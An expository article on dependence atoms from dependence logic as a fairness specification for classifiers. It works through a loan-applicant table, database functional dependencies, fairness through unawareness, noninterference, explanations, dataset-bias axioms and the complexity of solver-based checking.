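# Dependence atoms as a fairness specification: testing whether a classifier's decisions are determined by permitted features alone

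## Dependence atoms and the tables they describe

A dependence atom is a logical formula that is true of a table when the values in certain columns determine the value in another. If each row describes a person and one column records the decision that person received, the atom can serve as a fairness specification, requiring that people with the same permitted features get the same decision. The idea comes from logic and database theory. The literature on fair algorithms has nearly the same condition under other names, such as "fairness through unawareness".

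For example, a bank might record each loan applicant's income, arrears (missed payments on earlier debts), postcode and sex. A classifier, which is any rule or trained model that assigns a decision to each person's recorded features, then approves or refuses the loan. The permitted features are those on which the decision may depend, here income and arrears. A protected feature is one on which the decision must not depend, here sex. Postcode is neither permitted nor protected. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, protect women among other borrowers, but two organisations sued in October 2026 over changes that *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes as eliminating or narrowing three of the rule's protections.

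Eight people apply. N and S are two postcodes.

| Applicant | Income | Arrears | Postcode | Sex | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no | N | m | yes |
| 2 | high | no | S | f | yes |
| 3 | high | yes | N | m | yes |
| 4 | high | yes | S | f | no |
| 5 | low | no | N | m | no |
| 6 | low | no | S | f | no |
| 7 | low | yes | N | m | no |
| 8 | low | yes | S | f | no |

The classifier approves applicants who have a high income and either have no arrears or are male. It therefore rejects high-earning women with arrears but approves high-earning men with arrears.

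### Pairs of rows and functions

The violation can be seen only by comparing the rows for applicants 3 and 4. Applicant 4 has arrears and did not get the loan, which is consistent with a bank that refuses everyone with arrears. Applicant 3 has arrears and did get the loan, which is consistent with a bank that looks only at income.

*On Dependence Logic* (Galliani and Väänänen, 2013) puts the difficulty in mathematical terms. A single row always satisfies the obvious definition of dependence, which requires a function from the permitted features to the decision. A function gives exactly one output for each input. For applicant 4, it takes the input (high, yes) to the output "no" and has no other inputs. *The Logic of Approximate Dependence* (Väänänen, 2014) describes a payroll of six employees in which salary depends on department for everyone except Julia. Her row reads "department I, 130,000",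 which stands out only because her three colleagues in department I earn 120,000 each.

So the formula has to be true or false of a whole table. A table in this sense is a set of rows, each of which gives every variable (every column) a value. Logicians call the table a team and each row an assignment. Write s(A) for the values that a row s gives to the permitted features, and s(D) for the decision in that row. The definition is then:

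A table satisfies the dependence atom =(A; D) if and only if, for any two rows s and s′ in it, s(A) = s′(A) implies s(D) = s′(D).

Many logicians write a comma instead of the semicolon. Two rows with the same values for the permitted features but different decisions form a violating pair, so the atom is true exactly when the table contains no violating pair. A cell is the set of all rows that share one combination of permitted values. With income and arrears permitted, the eight applicants fall into four cells of two. Applicants 1 and 2 both get the loan. Applicants 5 and 6 are both denied it, as are 7 and 8. Applicants 3 and 4 get different decisions, so they are the only violating pair in the table, which is enough to make =(income, arrears; decision) false.

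Logicians have come close to the fairness reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dependence Logic* (2017) uses a table of job candidates with columns for nationality, score and outcome. The atom =(score; outcome) means that any two candidates with the same score have the same outcome, whatever else is true of them.

For a table with more than one row, the definition by pairs and the definition by a function are equivalent. Suppose first that there is a function f such that f(s(A)) = s(D) for every row s. If two rows agree on A, then f returns the same output for both, so they agree on D and the table has no violating pair. Now suppose that the table has no violating pair. For each combination of permitted values that occurs in the table, let f return the decision of any row with that combination. The choice of row does not matter, because all rows with the same permitted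 values have the same decision. The resulting function from A to D fits every row.

In the bank's table, f cannot be constructed because it would have to return both "yes" for applicant 3 and "no" for applicant 4 on the same input, (high, yes). Without applicant 4, f can be constructed. It returns "yes" for a high income, with or without arrears, and "no" for a low one. The definition in *Approximate Functional Dependencies* (Fröhlich, Häggblom and colleagues, 2026) explicitly limits the inputs of f to combinations that occur in the table. If nobody with a low income and arrears had applied, f would have no value for such a person, and the atom could still be true.

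Stating the atom in terms of pairs is more practical than stating it in terms of a function, because two people are enough to refute it and no one needs to check three rows together. Fröhlich, Kolaitis and Meier, in *Disjunctions of Two Dependence Atoms*, express this as a "coherence level", the smallest number k such that a formula is true of a table whenever it is true of every part with k rows. A dependence atom has level 2, whereas an ordinary condition such as "income is high" has level 1 because one can check it row by row.

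The atom =(income, arrears; decision) does not mention sex. Its truth depends only on the columns it names, a property logicians call locality, so it would still be false if the sex and postcode columns were deleted. The bank forbids dependence on sex by leaving it off the list of features the decision may depend on. That list also omits postcode and everything the bank did not record, and the atom does not distinguish between them. A violating pair is therefore evidence that something besides the permitted features made a difference. Applicants 3 and 4 differ in both sex and postcode, so we cannot tell from the table alone which of the two made the difference.

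### Origins in databases and logic

The relation was first studied in database theory, where E. F. Codd introduced it as "functional dependency" in a 1971 IBM research report. W. W. Armstrong published rules for reasoning about it in 1974. In a database, a functional dependency is usually a rule that the data must satisfy. The textbook chapter *Functional Dependencies* uses the example of an airline schedule in which each flight number has one departure time. The flight number determines the time, but the time does not determine the flight number, because flights 116 and 412 both leave at 1:25 p.m. Similarly, income and arrears may determine a bank's decision without the decision revealing anyone's income.

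Logicians reached the same relation less directly. In 1997 Wilfrid Hodges was working on independence-friendly logic, a formal language for stating that a value exists and that someone could choose it without knowing certain other values. Logicians had explained such statements through games in which the players do not see every move. Hodges wanted to build the meaning of a long formula from the meanings of its parts, and to do this he had to evaluate the parts on sets of assignments, whereas ordinary logic uses one assignment at a time. In *Logics of imperfect information*, he admits that for a while he almost believed he would need sets of sets, sets of those, and so on.

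The paper also uses the games to explain why plain sets suffice. A player who does not see the opponent's move cannot prepare a separate reply to each possibility and needs one that works for all of them, so it is enough to track which sets of situations allow the same strategy. Similarly, a loan officer who sees only income and arrears cannot tell applicants 3 and 4 apart and has to give both the same answer.

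Jouko Väänänen's book *Dependence Logic* (2007) then made dependence a basic formula, like "x = y", and added it to ordinary first-order logic. Galliani and Väänänen recall that Peter van Emde Boas had pointed out the link with databases to Väänänen in the autumn of 2005. The full logic, which also has "or", "for all" and "there exists", is far more powerful than a fairness check requires. The atom alone is enough to compare a bank's decisions with its list of permitted features.

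### Rules that hold in every table

If the list of permitted features is empty, the atom becomes =(D), the constancy atom, which is true when every row has the same decision. With nothing permitted, any two applicants count as alike, so all of them must get the same answer. The bank's table does not satisfy =(D), since three applicants got the loan and five did not. The sub-table of low earners, applicants 5 to 8, does satisfy it. A bank that rejected everyone would satisfy =(D), and therefore =(A; D) for any choice of A, which suggests that the atom does not measure whether a lender is generous or even sensible.

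A table with no rows or only one row satisfies every dependence atom, because a violation requires two rows. A bank with no applicants or only one therefore passes the test, whatever its classifier would decide for the next applicant.

They are also the extreme cases of a more general property, called downward closure. If a dependence atom is true of a table, it is true of every part of that table, since deleting rows can remove a violating pair but never create one. Galliani and Väänänen explain this by describing dependence as a restriction on how freely values can vary, and values in a smaller table have even less freedom. The independence atoms that logicians later added to the same framework are not downward closed, because they can be true of a table and false of a part of it.

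Downward closure also means that adding records cannot repair a violation. Once applicants 3 and 4 are in the records, =(income, arrears; decision) stays false however many applicants are added. New records can, however, make a satisfied atom false. Applicants 1, 2 and 3 together satisfy this one, but adding applicant 4 violates it.

An auditor also cannot check a table in parts and then combine the results. Suppose an auditor splits the bank's records by sex. Each half has four applicants, one for each combination of income and arrears, so each half satisfies =(income, arrears; decision). The decision depends on income alone among the men, and on both income and arrears among the women. Both are functions of the permitted features, but they give different decisions at the input (high, yes), so the combined table does not satisfy the atom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the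 same observation in general form to explain why "or" behaves oddly in dependence logic. When decisions are yes or no, any table can be split into the people who got the loan and the people who did not, and each group satisfies the atom because its decision is constant. The atom therefore tests fairness between groups only if the table includes both groups.

Permitting more features can make a false atom true, but never the reverse. Two rows can violate the atom only if they agree on every permitted feature, so adding a feature either reduces the number of pairs that could violate it or leaves that number unchanged. Eight applicants make 28 pairs, and the counts are as follows.

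| Permitted features | Pairs that agree on them | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28 | 15 |
| income | 12 | 3 |
| income, arrears | 4 | 1 |
| income, arrears, postcode | 0 | 0 |

When postcode is permitted, the atom is true, although the classifier and its decisions are unchanged. No two applicants now agree on all the permitted features, so there are no pairs to compare. Permitting sex instead of postcode gives the same two zeros. A bank can always pass by adding features to its permitted list, so the moral force of the specification depends mostly on the choice of A, and logic provides no basis for making that choice.

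Dependences can be chained. In the bank's table, postcode determines sex, since everyone in N is a man and everyone in S is a woman. Income, arrears and postcode therefore determine income, arrears and sex, which in turn determine the decision because the classifier uses nothing else. By transitivity, income, arrears and postcode determine the decision, and we can know this without looking at the decision column. The textbook chapter combines these steps into one rule: if =(A; B) and =(B, C; D) are both true of a table, so is =(A, C; D). Here A is postcode, B is sex, C is income with arrears, and D is the decision. The rule holds because two rows that agree on A and C also agree on B by the first atom, and therefore on D by the second.

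That rule and two others form a complete system. One is that any set of columns determines itself, =(A; A). The other is the rule about added features, by which =(A, B; D) is true whenever =(A; D) is. People often call the three rules Armstrong's axioms, though *Functional Dependencies* notes that they are not very similar to the ones Armstrong originally gave. "Complete" means that if a dependence atom is true in every table where certain others are true, repeated use of the three rules will derive it from them.

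The completeness proof constructs a two-row counterexample whenever a conclusion cannot be derived. Suppose the bank argues that income and arrears determine the decision, because postcode determines sex, and income, arrears and sex together determine the decision. The three rules do not yield that conclusion. A counterexample is a pair of rows that agree on every column derivable from income and arrears under the premises, and differ on all the others. Only income and arrears themselves are derivable, so the rows must differ in postcode, sex and decision. Applicants 3 and 4 are such a pair, and for them both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

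### Applicant numbers

The column of applicant numbers, not used so far, keeps applicants with identical data in separate rows. A table in logic is a set, so it cannot contain the same row twice. Without the numbers, a ninth applicant who matched applicant 1 in every column would share applicant 1's row. Dropping other columns can merge more rows. If we keep only income, arrears and decision, the eight applicants reduce to five distinct rows, because applicants 1 and 2 become identical, as do 5 and 6, and 7 and 8.

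Merging identical rows does not affect the dependence atom, because two identical rows have the same decision and cannot form a violating pair. *Logics with Multiteam Semantics* (2020) describes ordinary team semantics as a framework in which only the presence or absence of data matters. Merging does affect anything that involves counting. Three of the eight applicants got the loan, which is 37.5 per cent, but two of the five distinct rows have a "yes", which is 40 per cent. Väänänen encountered the same problem with atoms that allow a share of exceptions. Such an atom can change from true to false when someone deletes a column that it does not mention.

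In *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals*, Barbero and Sandu (2023) give every table an extra variable, Key, with a different value in each row, so that two people who are alike in everything else are still counted separately. The bank's applicant numbers serve the same purpose.

However, the applicant number must never count as a permitted feature. No two applicants share a number, so =(applicant; decision) is true of any table with one row per applicant, even if the bank lends only to men. By the rule about added features, the atom remains true when other features are listed alongside the number. Including an account number among the permitted features would have the same effect. Barbero and Sandu prevent this by not allowing any formula in their formal languages to mention Key. The bank's table likewise needs the number to distinguish applicants, but no tested atom may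 include it.

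## What the atom requires of a classifier

A dependence atom is true or false of a table, so testing a classifier's rule requires a table that lists inputs and the classifier's decision on each. The result can depend on which inputs the table includes.

The longest list is the feature space, which contains every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person has. A shorter list leaves out combinations ruled out by a constraint, which may come from the world (only employed people can be on maternity leave) or from how a programmer encoded the data. The shortest list contains only the people on record. "The decision depends only on permitted features" therefore has three readings, one for each list.

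### From the feature space to the records

The atom is a stronger requirement when it is applied to a larger table. Everyone on record has a combination of values that the constraints allow, and every allowed combination belongs to the feature space. So if the same classifier supplied all the decisions, the records are part of the table of allowed combinations, which is part of the table for the feature space. By downward closure, an atom that holds on the feature space also holds on the allowed combinations, and one that holds on the allowed combinations also holds on the records.

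The condition that all decisions come from the same classifier matters in practice. If a loan officer overrode some decisions, or the bank retrained its model mid-year, the records are no longer part of the larger tables. A violating pair is then evidence against the bank's procedure as a whole, but the classifier itself may still satisfy the atom.

The eight applicants show why neither implication can be reversed. The bank's four features have two values each, which gives 16 combinations. Suppose N is the postcode of a men's hostel and S is the postcode of a women's hostel, so only men can live in N and only women in S. This leaves eight possible combinations, which are exactly those of the eight applicants. Suppose also that applicant 4 never applied, so seven people are on record. The classifier still approves applicants who have a high income and either have no arrears or are male.

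| Table | Rows | Violating pairs if income and arrears are permitted | Violating pairs if postcode is permitted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole feature space | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Allowed combinations | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| People on record | 7 | 0 | 0 |

When income and arrears are the permitted features, the atom holds on the records only because the one woman whose application would have violated it did not apply. If postcode is also permitted, the atom holds for everyone who could ever apply, but it still fails on the feature space. The classifier would approve a man with a high income and arrears living in the women's hostel, and would refuse a woman there with the same income and arrears.

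However, an auditor should not always require the atom to hold on the whole feature space. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, describe a model that decides which employees get a bonus. It has separate yes-or-no columns for "male", "female" and "goals achieved", and its rule is "male and goals achieved, or female and goals achieved". Everyone in the example is either male or female, so the bonus goes to exactly those who achieved their goals. But the feature space also includes a row for an employee who achieved the goals and is neither male nor female, and under the rule this employee gets no bonus. If only "goals achieved" is permitted, that row forms a violating pair with each of the three other rows where the goals were achieved, although no two real employees could form any of these pairs.

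The right table depends on the question. The feature space is for checking what the program computes, the allowed combinations are for checking whether two comparable people could get different decisions, and the records are for checking whether two comparable people actually got different decisions.

### Unawareness and noninterference

Fairness through unawareness began as a condition on how an algorithm works, namely that it does not explicitly use the protected features. Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning*, replaced this with a condition on what the algorithm computes. Write x for the values of the unprotected features, y and y′ for any two combinations of protected values, and φ for the classifier. The classifier is fair if

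φ(x, y) = φ(x, y′) for all x, y and y′.

Any two rows of the feature space that agree on the unprotected features have the form (x, y) and (x, y′), so the condition is a dependence atom on the whole feature space, with all the unprotected features as A.

The two versions of unawareness differ when a program reads a protected feature that has no effect on the result. The German government publishes a Java program of about 1,500 lines for computing the wage tax that employers deduct from salaries. One of its 35 inputs is the employee's religion, because the program also computes church tax. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that religion has no influence on the wage tax in the versions for 2015 to 2023. The program would violate a ban on explicit use because it reads religion. The semantic condition applies to each output separately,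 and it holds for the wage-tax column, which the remaining inputs determine, but not for the church-tax column.

Teuber and Beckert call their condition unconditional noninterference, a term from computer security. A program that takes a secret input, such as a password, is secure in this sense if changing the secret never changes the output an attacker can see. Teuber and Beckert treat the protected feature as the secret and require P(g, u) = P(g′, u) for all protected values g and g′ and every unprotected input u. Ignatiev and colleagues use the same formula with different letters.

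Logicians who work on security have noticed the link with dependence atoms. *Linear-time Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* (2020) studies properties that relate several runs of a program, such as noninterference, and describes dependence atoms as possibly the most interesting addition to its logic for handling such properties. But in their work on *Violet*, a logic for proving programs secure, Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues (2026) know of no work that uses team semantics to reason about information flow at the program level. There also appears to be none that uses it for fairness.

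Belle (2023), in *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias*, also defines unawareness in logic, but uses a logic of knowledge and action that does not represent classifiers as objects. An agent takes a series of steps towards a goal, such as granting loans, and the series counts as unaware if the agent never knows anyone's protected feature. An agent that knows an applicant went to a boys' school can infer that he is male, so it fails, even if it approves everybody. A dependence atom would pass the agent that approves everybody, because the atom restricts only what decisions may vary with, not what the agent may know, and a constant decision does not vary with anything.

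### Features that are neither permitted nor protected

Ignatiev and colleagues, Teuber and Beckert, and Cooper and Bousdira sort inputs into two groups, protected and unprotected. The bank's postcode column does not fit this division, because the bank has neither permitted it nor declared it protected. Let O stand for all such features. Unawareness of the protected features requires =(A, O; D) on the feature space, while the fairness specification requires =(A; D).

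By the rule about added features, the specification implies unawareness, but unawareness doesn't imply the specification if O contains any features. A bank that lent to everyone in N and nobody in S would be unaware of sex, but two applicants with the same income and arrears could get different decisions because of their addresses. On the feature space, the two conditions agree for every classifier only if each feature is either permitted or protected. On a smaller table, they also agree if the constraints make the permitted features determine those in O, because =(A; O) and =(A, O; D) together yield =(A; D).

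Unawareness becomes equivalent to the atom if every feature that is not permitted is declared protected. The two still differ in who has to act when the data change. If the bank starts to record which phone each applicant uses, unawareness allows the classifier to use that feature until somebody adds it to the protected list, whereas the atom forbids it until somebody permits it. The atom therefore puts the burden of justification on the bank, but it also forbids some features that predict repayment and have nothing to do with sex.

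### What the atom establishes when some combinations are impossible

Cooper and Bousdira define unawareness under constraints by requiring that any two allowed inputs with the same unprotected values get the same decision. This is the pairwise definition of the dependence atom, applied to the table of allowed inputs. They also prove a result about how much this condition establishes.

A completion of a classifier is another classifier that covers the whole feature space and makes the same decision on every allowed combination. The result is that a classifier satisfies unawareness under the constraints if and only if it has a completion that satisfies unawareness on the whole feature space. The "if" half again follows from downward closure. For the "only if" half, Cooper and Bousdira construct the completion the same way as the function f for a table without violating pairs. Each combination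 of values gets the decision of any allowed combination with the same unprotected values. If no allowed combination has those unprotected values, it gets some fixed decision, such as "no".

For the bank, with income, arrears and postcode permitted, the construction gives a classifier that ignores sex and approves applicants who have a high income and either have no arrears or live in N. It agrees with the bank's classifier about every man in N and every woman in S. The two disagree only about people who cannot exist, such as a woman in the men's hostel with a high income and arrears. The bank's classifier refuses her, and the constructed classifier approves her.

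If the atom holds on the allowed combinations, the bank could switch to a classifier that uses only permitted features without changing the decision for any possible applicant. The present classifier may still use sex, and in this example it does, but the constraint excludes the combinations that would reveal this.

The same construction works for the records but establishes less. For the seven people on record, it gives the same rule as for the table without applicant 4, which is to approve everyone with a high income. That rule would also approve applicant 4, whom the bank's classifier refuses.

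### Reasons for a single decision

An applicant refused by the bank is more likely to ask about her own case than about the classifier. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason for a decision as a set of the person's own feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are, where no proper subset also guarantees it. Over the whole feature space, the reasons for the bank's decisions are as follows.

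| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | high income and no arrears; high income and male |
| 2 | yes | high income and no arrears |
| 3 | yes | high income and male |
| 4 | no | arrears and female |
| 5, 6, 7 | no | low income |
| 8 | no | low income; arrears and female |

For a single decision, the atom requires that the person's permitted values contain a sufficient reason for it. They may also include values that the reason doesn't need. Applicant 5, for example, has a low income and no arrears, and the income alone determines the decision. If everyone's permitted values contain a sufficient reason, everyone in a given cell gets the same decision, so the atom is true. The converse also holds. In the bank's case, six decisions pass and two fail, those for applicants 3 and 4. Cooper and Bousdira use a version of a sufficient reason without the minimality condition,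 called a weak abductive explanation, in which the guarantee has to cover only the allowed combinations.

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it includes a protected feature. If even one sufficient reason for a decision includes a protected feature, the classifier is biased, even if that decision is not. In their example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich town. Sex and home town are protected. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result suffice. But her grades and home town would also have sufficed, so there must be applicants whose home town decides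 the outcome. For example, Nancy and Heather are both women with good grades who failed the exam, and the college admits only Heather because she comes from a rich town.

Applicant 8 could argue about her refusal in the same way. The bank can say that it refuses everyone with a low income, and she can reply that it also refuses every woman with arrears. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a similar dispute and define a notion of fairness for each side. A decision is existentially fair if at least one explanation of it is free of protected features, and universally fair if all of them are. The atom's version for one decision corresponds to existential fairness, which supports the bank's side. There is no such dispute about a whole classifier on the feature space, because all its decisions are universally fair exactly when it satisfies unawareness. If low income were the bank's only ground for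 refusal, applicant 8 could not cite being a woman with arrears as a second reason.

### Axioms for a test of dataset bias

Ignatiev and colleagues use a slightly different criterion for datasets. They call a dataset biased if it contains two records that agree on all unprotected features, differ on the protected ones and have different decisions. The dependence atom does not require the records to differ on protected features, so two men with the same income and arrears also violate it if only one gets the loan.

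The paper's example has four records of students hiking on a sunny, windless day without classes or exams. For each gender, one student enjoyed the hike and one did not. The criterion finds two biased pairs, each with one student of each gender. The atom =(weather, classes, exams; enjoyment) has four violating pairs, since it also counts the two pairs of the same gender. The two tests can disagree only if some people with identical features, including protected ones, got different decisions. In a dataset without such contradictions, one can test for bias by deleting the protected columns and checking whether contradictions appear.

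Ignatiev and colleagues argue that their criterion is the only one that satisfies four axioms and can also tell datasets apart. The axioms are:

- **Coding independence.** Renaming values or decisions makes no difference, and neither does merging two protected features into one or two unprotected features into one.
- **Lack of arbitrariness.** A dataset in which everyone has the same protected values is not biased.
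- **Monotonicity.** Deleting unprotected features never makes a biased dataset unbiased.
- **Simplicity.** Two different decisions are enough to prove bias.

At least one dataset must also count as biased under the criterion, and at least one dataset in which both the decisions and the protected values vary must count as unbiased.

The proof is by elimination. Coding independence reduces the features to two, one unprotected and one protected, and lets a criterion depend only on whether values are equal. By simplicity, the criterion must be based on two records with different decisions. By lack of arbitrariness, their protected values must also differ. If the criterion required their unprotected values to differ too, deleting all unprotected features would remove the bias, which monotonicity forbids. If it placed no condition on the unprotected values, it would find bias wherever a man and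 a woman got different decisions, as high-earning applicant 1 and low-earning applicant 6 did. Every dataset in which decisions and protected values both vary contains such a pair, so the criterion would find bias in all of them. The unprotected values must therefore be equal.

How convincing this is depends on the premises. Coding independence removes all order and distance between values, so incomes of 30,000 and 30,001 become as different as 30,000 and 300,000. This excludes "fairness through awareness", a family of measures that compare people who are similar according to some distance. Coding independence also makes approval and refusal interchangeable, so a criterion cannot treat a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful approval. The dependence atom has the same limitations.

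Monotonicity is easier to defend. Ignatiev and colleagues considered a rival criterion by which a dataset is fair if, among people with the same unprotected values, the same set of decisions occurs in each protected group. The four hikers example would be fair by this criterion. But suppose a bank lends to men only if they have a high income and to women only if they have a low one. Its data are unfair by the rival criterion when the income column is included. Without that column, both sexes have some approvals and some refusals, so the data count as fair. Monotonicity also has a drawback, because Ignatiev and colleagues prove that no criterion can satisfy all these conditions and also ignore irrelevant unprotected features, since enough irrelevant features make every record unique.

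Simplicity is the most important axiom, but its formal statement is weaker than its verbal one. The formula requires only that every biased dataset contain two records that would be a biased dataset on their own. A test that reports bias whenever a man and a woman get the same decision is absurd, yet it satisfies every condition as formally stated, because the formula does not require the two decisions to differ.

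The formula also allows bias to vanish when records are added. One example is a test that reports bias whenever men and women have different approval rates. If the rates differ, some man and some woman got different decisions, and in a dataset of just those two the rates are 100 and 0 per cent. The test therefore satisfies the formula, and it also satisfies the other conditions if identical records count separately. But adding more applicants to that pair can make the rates equal, and the test then reports no bias. To exclude this test, the proof needs the extra premise that any dataset containing a biased pair is biased, which means that being unbiased has to be downward closed.

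The argument is valid with that premise, but it then assumes from the start that approval rates are not what matters. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves call simplicity restrictive and justify it only for explainable AI, where a short proof of bias is valuable in itself. In security research, *Hypercollecting Semantics and its Application to Static Analysis of Information Flow* (2016) explains that two runs of a program can refute the simplest form of noninterference, but that policies limiting how much information may flow can involve more than two runs, sometimes without any upper bound. A lender might similarly promise that applicants with the same permitted features will get at most two different interest rates, and it would take three applicants to show that the lender broke this promise.

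The dependence atom fails only one of the premises, lack of arbitrariness. That premise makes sense when testing whether the bank discriminates by sex, since the records of men alone cannot show this. It does not suit a test of whether permitted features settle the decision, because two men with the same income and arrears but different decisions are enough to show that they do not. If we instead require the verdict to stay the same when someone alters the protected column, the criterion can compare only decisions and unprotected values. The same elimination, with the stronger form of simplicity, then leads to the dependence atom. Whether the axioms favour unawareness or the atom therefore depends on which of the two properties we want to test.

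### Decisions made partly at random

Two identical applicants may also get different decisions because the bank tossed a coin. Suppose it tosses a coin for each applicant with a high income and arrears, whatever their sex, and gives the loan if the coin lands heads. If applicant 3 gets heads and applicant 4 gets tails, their decisions violate =(income, arrears; decision), although sex played no part. Ascari and colleagues similarly observe that noninterference stops being useful for programs with arbitrary choices, because two runs from the same state can have different outputs.

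One remedy is to treat the source of randomness as another variable. A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Teuber and Beckert note that enlarging a probabilistic algorithm's unprotected input can make it deterministic. The specification then becomes =(income, arrears, seed; decision), which requires that people with the same permitted features and seed get the same decision. The coin-tossing bank satisfies this on the feature space, where every seed is paired with every kind of applicant.

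When the seed is a permitted feature, satisfying the atom on the records means little. If each applicant gets a fresh seed, no two rows share one, so the atom is true of any bank's records. Including an account number among the permitted features would have the same effect. A real test requires running the classifier again on applicant 4's data with applicant 3's seed. The bank must also choose seeds without regard to the applicant, because a seed computed from first names could bring sex back into the decision through a permitted variable.

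It is debatable whether fairness requires the same decision for the same seed. In a lottery where men get the loan on heads and women get it on tails, everyone has an even chance. But on any toss, a man and a woman with the same income and arrears get opposite results, so the atom that includes the seed is false. Ascari and colleagues classify an equivalent program as secure. The program adds a random bit to a secret number and outputs whether the sum is odd, which reveals nothing about the secret. By their definition, a secret and an output are independent if every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the other.

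That definition ignores how often each combination occurs. It would also accept a lottery with 100 equally likely seeds in which men win on 99 and women on one, because both men and women can win or lose. The atom with the seed rejects this lottery because a man and an otherwise identical woman get different decisions on at least 98 seeds. A comparison of probabilities would accept the heads-or-tails lottery and reject the one with 100 seeds.

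## Checking the atom on records and on a model

How an auditor can check a dependence atom depends on what the bank provides. With records of past decisions, the auditor can check whether the atom holds among the people on record. With the classifier's code or parameters, the auditor can sometimes check whether it holds over the whole feature space. An auditor who can only submit applications and see the decisions can estimate how often the atom fails, but can rarely show that it always holds.

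### Grouping the records

Comparing every pair of rows takes too long for a large table, since a million applicants make about 500 billion pairs. A program can instead read the table once and store one decision per cell in a hash table, a data structure that takes roughly the same time to look up a key however many entries it holds. The key is the row's combination of permitted values. If the key has no entry yet, the program stores the row's decision. Otherwise it compares the row's decision with the stored one, and if they differ, it has found a violating pair.

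With income and arrears permitted, the program needs only half of the bank's table:

| Applicant | Key | Decision | Decision already stored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high, no | yes | none | store "yes" |
| 2 | high, no | yes | yes | same |
| 3 | high, yes | yes | none | store "yes" |
| 4 | high, yes | no | yes | violating pair |

The program can stop there, because the atom stays false whatever the remaining records contain. If every row matches the decision stored for its cell, the atom is true of the records. The running time is proportional to the number of rows. The program can also store applicant numbers next to the decisions and print the violating pair, as long as the numbers are not part of the key.

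The program counts violating pairs by multiplying the number of approvals by the number of refusals in each cell, then adds the products. If income is the only permitted feature, the high earners have three approvals and one refusal, so they contribute three violating pairs. The low earners have no approvals, so they contribute none.

The test for dataset bias by Ignatiev and colleagues works similarly and also takes linear time. For each combination of unprotected values, their algorithm collects the decisions and the protected values that occur with it. It reports bias if some combination has at least two different decisions and at least two different sets of protected values. Such a combination always includes two people who differ in both protected values and decision. For example, if two men with the same unprotected values receive different decisions, a woman with those values must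 receive a different decision from at least one of them.

Unlike the grouping program, the algorithm never reports bias in a cell where everyone has the same protected values. It also groups by all unprotected features, including postcode, so the bank's eight applicants pass. A pass from either program applies only to the people on record.

### Searching the feature space with a solver

The grouping program could also check the feature space if auditors first ran the classifier on every combination of values. The bank's features have only 16 combinations, but 60 yes-or-no features have more than a billion billion, which is too many to list. For a model that large, auditors can instead use a solver to look for a violating pair without listing them all.

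A SAT solver takes a formula made of yes-or-no variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". It either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers and arithmetic. The formula for the atom describes two applicants, x and x′:

C(x) and C(x′) and x(A) = x′(A) and φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Here C stands for the constraints, x(A) for the applicant's permitted values and φ for the classifier. Cooper and Bousdira give this formula for unawareness, where A contains all the unprotected features. They note that a single call to a SAT solver settles the question if the constraints and the classifier can both be written as Boolean formulas. Researchers have encoded several kinds of model this way, including random forests.

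For the bank, let h mean high income, a arrears and m male. The classifier is "h and (not a or m)". When income and arrears are permitted, the two applicants share h and a but can differ in sex, so without constraints the solver has to make these two expressions differ:

h and (not a or m)

h and (not a or m′)

It can do so by making h, a and m true and m′ false, which describes a man and a woman who both have a high income and arrears. If postcode is also permitted, and we add the constraint that only men live in N and only women in S, the two applicants must share a postcode and therefore a sex. The two expressions are then always equal, so the formula has no solution. This proves that the atom holds for everyone the constraints allow, including people who have never applied.

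To check unawareness, Ignatiev and colleagues search only for pairs that differ in a single protected feature. This is enough if every combination of values is possible, because one can turn any applicant into their counterpart by changing one feature at a time, and if the two applicants get different decisions, the decision must change at one of the steps. The same shortcut works for the atom with the features that are not permitted, but it can fail when constraints rule out some combinations. For example, applicants 3 and 4 differ in both sex and postcode. Changing only one of these gives either a woman in the men's hostel or a man in the women's hostel. Neither can exist, so a search limited to single changes would miss the only violating pair among the allowed combinations.

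### Worst-case difficulty

SAT solvers can often handle formulas with millions of variables, but probably no method is fast for every classifier. Cooper and Bousdira prove that testing unawareness is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a violating pair, and checking it means running the classifier twice. "Complete" means one can quickly translate every other question in the class into this one. A method fast for every classifier would therefore give a fast method for all of these questions, and P would equal NP, which few computer scientists expect.

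To prove completeness, suppose a bank approves every man, and approves a woman exactly when she meets at least one condition on a long list, such as "high income, no arrears and a permanent job". Every feature except sex is permitted. A man and an otherwise identical woman get different decisions exactly when she meets none of the conditions. The atom therefore holds on the feature space if and only if every possible combination of the other features meets at least one condition. Deciding this is the same as deciding whether a formula in disjunctive normal form is always true, which is coNP-complete, so checking the atom is at least as hard.

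Even simple models can be hard to check. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees, finding a violating pair is NP-hard even if each tree has only one split. For example, suppose each feature is worth a whole number of points, men get one extra point, and the bank approves anyone whose total exceeds 1,000. Sex then matters only for applicants whose other points add up to exactly 1,000. Deciding whether such an applicant can exist is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is difficult only when the numbers are very large; with ordinary scores, a computer can quickly list all reachable totals.

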